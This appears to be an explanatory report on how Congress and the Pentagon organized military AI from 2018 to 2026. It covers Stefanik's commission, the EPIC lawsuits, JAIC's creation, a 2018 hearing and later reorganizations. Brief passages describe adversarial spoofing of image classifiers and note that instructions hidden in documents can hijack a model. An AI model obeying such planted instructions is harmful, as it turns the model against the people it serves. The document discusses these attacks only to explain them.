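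The final report ran to more than 700 pages. In a passage that HSToday quoted, the commissioners wrote that "AI is going to reorganize the world" and that America had to lead. They wanted the armed forces ready to use AI widely by 2025, and non-defense spending on AI research doubled every year until it reached $32 billion in 2026. They also proposed a White House technology council led by the Vice President and an academy to train digital specialists for the government. This was much closer to the strategy Stefanik had asked for than anything in the 2018 law. But the largest proposals needed money and presidential support, and neither the council nor the academy was created.

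The commissioners opposed a worldwide ban on autonomous weapons. They argued that well-designed and properly tested weapons could comply with the law of war, and doubted that a ban could be enforced. They also wanted the United States to state clearly that only humans could authorize the use of nuclear weapons, and to seek the same commitment from China and Russia. Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed that principle in November 2024. Many others had also urged it, so the Commission can claim only part of the credit.

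### Two words in court

The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), an advocacy group in Washington, asked for the Commission's records and sued in September 2019 to get them. Its case relied on two laws. The Freedom of Information Act gives the public a right to the records of executive agencies, with exceptions. The Federal Advisory Committee Act requires groups that advise the President or agencies to open their meetings and papers to the public.

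Stefanik's wording was decisive under the Freedom of Information Act. H.R. 5356 had placed the commission "in the executive branch" and called it an "independent establishment", and section 1051 kept both phrases. The government argued that a body that only gave advice was not an agency. In December 2019 Judge Trevor McFadden ruled for EPIC because the Act covers any "establishment in the executive branch", and Congress had described the Commission in almost exactly those terms.

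In his second ruling, in June 2020, McFadden held that the Commission was also an advisory committee because Congress had created it to give advice. He rejected the government's argument that one body could not be both an agency and an advisory committee. The next month the Commission approved recommendations at a public meeting.

Stefanik probably did not intend any of this, since her bill, unlike Ernst and Cortez Masto's, did not even require the commission to publish its reports. Congress later placed a similar commission, on biotechnology, in the legislative branch (U.S. Congress, *National Security Commission on Emerging Biotechnology*, 2023), where the Freedom of Information Act does not apply. In June 2026 Mike Lawler, a New York Republican, proposed a commission on quantum computing in another amendment to that year's defense bill and copied the older wording, including "independent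 establishment".

### How much credit is Stefanik due?

Langevin praised Stefanik's work on the Commission. Members of Congress routinely praise each other, so the legislative texts are better evidence, and they support him. Stefanik wrote the first bill for the Commission, and she and Langevin got it into the House's defense bill when the Senate's bill had nothing like it. Without them, the 2018 law would probably have contained section 238 but no commission.

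Others had wanted a national plan before Stefanik. The Obama administration published three AI reports in 2016, including a strategic plan for research, and Delaney and Cantwell's 2017 bill would have created a federal advisory committee on AI. Others made similar calls in 2018. Five days before Stefanik introduced her bill, Work argued for a national push and a "national AI agency" at the launch of a think tank's AI group, according to Federal Times.

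Will Hurd, a Texas Republican, and Robin Kelly, an Illinois Democrat, led another House subcommittee that held hearings on AI from February 2018. Their September report, *Rise of the Machines* (Hurd and Kelly, 2018), also called for leadership from Congress and the White House. Its main recommendation, more federal money for research, was more concrete than a request for a strategy. It gave more space to jobs, privacy and bias than Stefanik did. Unlike Hurd and Kelly, Stefanik had the advantage of helping to write the NDAA.

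The Commission also did not satisfy those who wanted a national strategy. In December 2018 the Center for a New American Security, the think tank that had hosted Work, published *Congress Can Help the United States Lead in Artificial Intelligence*. The think tank welcomed the Commission but said that over a dozen other countries had national AI strategies and that the United States still needed a comprehensive one.

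On February 11, 2019, Trump signed an executive order launching the American AI Initiative, which he presented as a coordinated federal strategy. The order directed agencies to prioritize AI in their research budgets, open more government data, help set technical standards and train workers. It provided no new money. The Commission had not yet met, so the order can't have drawn on its advice, and the White House had been working on AI policy separately since at least its industry summit of May 2018. Stefanik may have added to the pressure for the order, but the evidence that she influenced it is much weaker than the evidence for her influence on the Commission.

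### Stefanik after the final report

By the time the Commission finished, Stefanik was in the minority, as ranking member of the new subcommittee on cyber and innovative technologies. At a joint hearing on the report in March 2021, she called its conclusions "profound and disturbing", as Osborn reported in *The U.S. Is At Risk Of Losing Future Wars To China*. She told members that China would achieve superiority within a decade unless the United States fixed its organizational and investment problems by 2025. The commissioners had been more guarded, writing that China had the power, talent and ambition to overtake the United States in AI within ten years if trends did not change. Stefanik had overstated China's AI plan in much the same way in 2018.

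Later in 2021 she and Langevin returned to the method that had worked before, adding nearly a dozen amendments based on the Commission's recommendations to the House committee's defense bill, according to Defense Daily's *Lawmakers Secure Several AI Commission Recommendations In HASC's FY '22 NDAA*. The amendments included an assessment of new ways to contract for AI and goals for the Pentagon's readiness to use it. By then Stefanik had become chair of the House Republican Conference, a party leadership post with duties well beyond defense technology.

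## What did the December 2018 hearing show about the Pentagon's organization of AI?

While Congress was writing section 238 and the Commission into law, the Pentagon set up the Joint Artificial Intelligence Center (JAIC). On December 11, 2018, in the subcommittee's last hearing under Stefanik, the two officials who shared responsibility for AI explained how JAIC would work. Their division of labor made sense, but JAIC had about 30 people and no control over other offices' projects or money. No member asked whether it could do its job with those limits.

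### The roundtable and the order

On June 21, 2018, Stefanik led a closed roundtable on commercial AI. The companies included Accenture, FireEye, Boston Consulting Group and Pilot.ai, according to ExecutiveGov's *House Subcommittee, Tech Industry Meet to Discuss Artificial Intelligence*. In a public statement, she praised Project Maven and said that the Pentagon's pilot programs had made progress but "now we must scale to success", as Pomerleau reported for C4ISRNET. Langevin recalled in December that he had complained at the roundtable of a "disjointed, ad hoc approach" to AI across the department.

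Six days after the roundtable, Deputy Secretary of Defense Patrick Shanahan signed the order that created JAIC. The timing is almost certainly a coincidence, because plans for an AI center were already under way. The Defense Innovation Board had proposed one in October 2016, as GovAI's *JAIC* recounts, and by April 2018 Pentagon officials were saying that a center would be set up to house roughly 600 AI projects, according to MeriTalk.

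The board had wanted a center for applied research, but Shanahan gave JAIC the job of getting AI into use. He put it under Dana Deasy, the Chief Information Officer, who was responsible for the department's computers and networks. According to Breaking Defense's *Joint Artificial Intelligence Center Created Under DoD CIO* (2018), the services and defense agencies had to coordinate with the center on any AI initiative costing more than $15 million a year, and Deasy had 30 days to propose the first projects and 90 days to start them. Shanahan chose Project Maven as the first, in the same month that Google decided to leave it. The Under Secretary for Research and Engineering, whom Stefanik had wanted to lead, was to keep promoting new AI technology but had no defined role in the center.

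The Pentagon also sent Congress its first AI strategy in 2018, as a classified annex to the National Defense Strategy. An unclassified summary came out in February 2019, according to Department of Defense testimony the following month. It made JAIC the focal point for using AI to transform "all functions of the Department".

### Who would do what

The December hearing lasted an hour, until members had to leave for votes. Deasy had come to the Pentagon from JPMorgan Chase, where he managed over 40,000 technologists. The other witness was Lisa Porter, deputy to Under Secretary Mike Griffin. In the transcript, the House Armed Services Committee's *Department of Defense's Artificial Intelligence Structure, Investments, and Applications* (2019), Porter divides the work by how soon it should pay off:

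- JAIC would take AI that already worked and spread it through the armed forces.
- The Defense Innovation Unit would look for what companies could offer within 12 to 24 months and try it out on a small scale.
- DARPA would work on hard problems that companies were unlikely to solve, because the research was too risky or had no market.

The researchers were supposed to pass new methods to JAIC, which would report back on how the methods performed in real use.

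The best example was predictive maintenance. Mechanics often replace parts on a fixed schedule or after the parts break. Predictive software uses patterns in sensor readings and repair records from before earlier failures to predict which parts may fail next. Porter (2018) told members in *Department Of Defense's Artificial Intelligence Structures, Investments, And Applications* that the Defense Innovation Unit had chosen a supplier to the commercial airlines for a six-month trial on the E-3 Sentry, a radar plane. The unit and JAIC were extending the method to other aircraft and to the Army's Bradley Fighting Vehicle.

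Deasy made predictive maintenance a "national mission initiative", his term for a problem that several services shared and that JAIC would tackle itself, with experts on loan from across the department. He explained in his written statement, *Department of Defense's Artificial Intelligence Structure, Investments, and Applications* (2018), that JAIC was starting with the Army's H-60 helicopters because they had enough data to train a program and the savings would be easy to measure. A "component mission initiative" was a project that a single service or agency would run itself, using JAIC's tools, standards and advice. Software to maintain one type of Air Force plane would normally be a component initiative.

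The other early initiatives were Maven's image analysis, disaster relief and detecting intruders in Pentagon networks. Air & Space Forces Magazine noted that JAIC had already worked with disaster teams on a prototype during Hurricane Florence, but Deasy told the subcommittee little about it. Each project was also meant to produce data and software that the next one could reuse.

JAIC had nearly 30 staff, including ten the services had recently sent. Deasy announced that JAIC was "open for business" at an industry day that drew more than 600 people, according to *Artificial intelligence experts address getting capabilities to warfighters* (Cronk, 2018). He did not give the subcommittee a budget for JAIC.

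DARPA had much more to spend. Its AI Next program was to receive $2 billion over five years, or about $400 million a year, which Porter called a reasonable level. She was especially proud of DARPA's AI Exploration effort, which had funded research on whether building physics into machine learning would let programs learn from less data. It had made 16 awards of about $1 million each within 90 days of announcing the topic. That is very quick for a government agency, though the awards came to less than 1 percent of what DARPA planned to spend on AI Next.

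Deasy said in his written statement that coordinating the larger projects did not mean that JAIC would "control the execution of these projects or the funding". This was a weakness in the plan, because JAIC could encourage a service to use common tools and test its software properly but could not make it do so. Deasy expected JAIC to have a greater role "over time, when properly resourced".

### Porter's six limits

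Porter thought there was a good deal of hype about AI and listed six reasons why a system that did well commercially might fail the military.

The first was the choice of metric. Commercial image searches mostly aim for precision, so that someone who asks for cats gets only cats, and few users mind if the search misses many other cat pictures. An analyst looking for missile launchers needs high recall, which means missing as few as possible, and will accept some false alarms. If a set of images shows ten launchers, a program that flags five, all of them real, has perfect precision but misses half. A program that flags twenty, including all ten, is wrong half the time but much more useful to the analyst. Porter added that the Pentagon had often never measured how well its existing systems performed, so it could not tell how good an AI system had to be to justify the cost.

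Porter's second limit was that people had to label the training data. He gave the example of the pictures used for the ImageNet contest. Fei-Fei Li's team had needed two years and more than 50,000 workers in 167 countries to label about 15 million images. The third limit was that, even with labels, programs trained on pictures from the internet did poorly on satellite or drone images. The fourth was that the systems could not explain their results, which made them hard to trust. The fifth was that they needed a lot of computing power, which is scarce on a battlefield.

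The last limit Porter described was AI's vulnerability to spoofing, or being deliberately fooled. Researchers had put pieces of tape on a stop sign, a change a person would hardly have noticed, and an AI system took it for a 45-mile-an-hour speed limit sign. Porter said that people were publishing new tricks like this almost daily, and that DARPA had made defenses against them a main aim of AI Next.

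By the end of 2026 the need for labels has eased the most. Large models learn mainly from unlabeled text and images, and need human-labeled examples mostly for later refinement. They also cope much better with unfamiliar material, though they can still fail on it without warning. The other four limits still hold. People still have to decide which errors matter most. Models can give reasons in fluent English, but these don't always match how they reached the answer. The largest models need vastly more computing power than those of 2018. Attackers can now also spoof a model by hiding instructions in a document or web page it will read.

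### What members asked

Stefanik began with the headlines about America's "looming defeat" in AI and asked whether the country was falling behind. She quoted a Foreign Policy article that said China planned an AI sector worth $150 billion by 2030. In January, Ro Khanna had mistaken almost the same figure for government funding, but Stefanik correctly used it for the size of the sector.

Porter replied that the United States was ahead but in danger of losing its lead. Stefanik asked how anyone could measure the lead. Porter pointed to the country's university researchers, to decades of funding from DARPA and the National Science Foundation, and to companies that turned research into products quickly. These were plausible reasons for a lead, but they did not show how large it was. Porter said the answer to what Stefanik called the "race for data" was to develop methods that needed less data,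 not just to label more of it. Researchers did find a way to avoid most of the labeling, but their models went on to use far more data than before.

Langevin asked Deasy how the Pentagon would make sure it owned the data collected under its authority. Deasy talked about formats, standards and cloud computing. "You didn't answer my question," Langevin told him. Deasy then said it was too early for a general policy and that JAIC would first have to settle ownership case by case. Ralph Abraham, a Louisiana Republican, preferred to set rules first. He recalled a messy dispute over who owned the patent on a drug that a Veterans Affairs doctor had developed. Deasy confirmed that companies would own some of the algorithms they supplied for Maven. Ownership matters because a military that does not control its data and software may find it hard to change suppliers.

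Stefanik also asked how JAIC would absorb the hundreds of AI projects Shanahan had mentioned in earlier testimony. Deasy said some were closer to "business analytics", meaning ordinary software for finding patterns in business data. His answer was candid but awkward, because JAIC was supposed to coordinate the department's AI. Congress's new definition of AI was little help, since it covered much of what Deasy wanted to leave out.

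Don Bacon, a Nebraska Republican, asked whether the purchasing rules had to change. Deasy thought they did, because they often required him to describe a finished product a year or more ahead. He wanted to plan for 90 or 120 days, try something and perhaps replace it.

Rick Larsen, a Washington Democrat, asked whether military recruits were ready to work with AI. In a written answer after the hearing, Deasy called the existing workforce and the supply of recruits a "critical shortfall" and estimated that the department needed several thousand people with specialist skills. His recommendations included teaching computational thinking from middle school, which was worthwhile but could not have produced many recruits before the mid-2020s.

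### What they did not ask

No member asked about autonomous weapons, although Langevin had raised human control of lethal systems in 2015. Nobody mentioned Google's withdrawal from Project Maven, even though Deasy presented Maven as the model for JAIC. In his written statement, Deasy said that JAIC was helping the Defense Innovation Board develop principles for military AI, and he listed nuclear command and control among his other responsibilities, but no member asked about either. Members had more questions than the hour allowed, so their silence does not prove that they did not care. But the public record of the subcommittee's only hearing devoted to the Pentagon's AI contains very little about what the military should refuse to do with the technology.

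Members asked about recruitment, data and espionage, but they did not ask the questions that mattered most for JAIC, which were about its budget and what would happen if a military service ignored it.

### From JAIC to the Super Intelligence Office

In December 2018, Lieutenant General Jack Shanahan, JAIC's first director (not the Shanahan who created it), asked the RAND Corporation to carry out the study that section 238 required. *The Department of Defense Posture for Artificial Intelligence* (Tarraf, Shelton and colleagues, 2019) drew on 68 interviews in government and 34 in companies and universities. Many interviewees could not say what JAIC was for. JAIC could catalogue the department's AI projects but lacked the authority to stop one that did not fit the strategy. The strategy had no baselines or measures of success.

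JAIC had commissioned the study and stood to gain from a finding that it needed more power. The finding is still credible, because Deasy had told the subcommittee much the same about JAIC's authority. Tarraf and colleagues also examined testing, which had come up at the hearing mainly as a cause of delay. They judged that testing was "nowhere close to ensuring the performance and safety of AI applications", especially where a failure could kill people.

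JAIC did not last long after Congress moved it up to the Deputy Secretary of Defense. In February 2022 the Pentagon replaced it with a Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office, which also took on data and other digital work, according to the Government Accountability Office (GAO), Congress's auditor. In August 2025 the Pentagon put that office under the Under Secretary for Research and Engineering, an arrangement close to what Stefanik had wanted in January 2018.

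In September 2026 President Trump ordered federal agencies to call AI "super intelligence", and on November 13 the Pentagon renamed its Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO) the Super Intelligence Office. The office's programs were to continue without interruption, according to Newsroom America's *Department of War Renames CDAO as Super Intelligence Office* (2026). They include the Maven Smart System, an intelligence and command system that Palantir built and that descends from Project Maven. The Defense Innovation Unit remains separate, and its new head reports directly to the Secretary of Defense, according to a source quoted in Vincent's *Travis Metz to lead DIU as Owen West takes 'leave of absence'* (2026).

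### Were the faults mended?

The Pentagon has done best at getting AI into use, which was JAIC's main purpose. Use of the Maven Smart System surged across the services in 2026, after the department's leaders ordered its conversion into a permanent program. This fits the forecast in *The Department of Defense's Posture for Artificial Intelligence* (Tarraf, Shelton and colleagues, 2021) that AI to support missions would take five to ten years from 2019 to spread widely. JAIC's contribution is harder to judge because Maven is older than JAIC. JAIC also planned a shared software platform for everyone's use, but the Pentagon merged key parts of it into another system and later confirmed that it had ended support for the platform, according to GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2022), whose status notes run into 2025.

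The Pentagon has only partly addressed Langevin's complaint that its approach was disjointed. In 2023 it replaced its 2018 strategy and promised the performance measures that the first had lacked. But GAO had also recommended that the Pentagon define which organizations were responsible for what in AI, and by August 2025 the department still had not issued the directive meant to do so. The central AI office has also changed its name or its place in the hierarchy four times since 2018, which can't have helped.

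The Pentagon now has a better idea of which AI projects it is running. JAIC produced a first inventory in April 2021, listing 215 projects in the Navy and 80 in the Air Force, according to Nextgov's *DOD's AI portfolio skews toward research, GAO reports* (2022). The inventory left out classified projects and those paid for from operations and maintenance budgets, so it was far from a full answer to Stefanik's question.

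The workforce shortfall has proved the hardest of these problems to fix. Five years after Deasy's answer, GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2023) found that the Pentagon could not fully identify who was in its AI workforce or which jobs needed AI skills. Without that information, the Pentagon cannot determine how many more specialists it needs. It planned to finish labeling the relevant jobs in its personnel systems by September 2026 and to complete the wider work by March 2027, but as of September 2025 it had not given GAO a further progress update.

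Outsiders can also see less of the organization than before. Vincent (2026) reported in *Questions about DOD's frontier AI organization linger after Trump-ordered rebrand* that in November 2026 the office's website named only its head, Cameron Stanley, and his principal deputy. Pentagon spokespeople would not confirm who was running the Maven Smart System.
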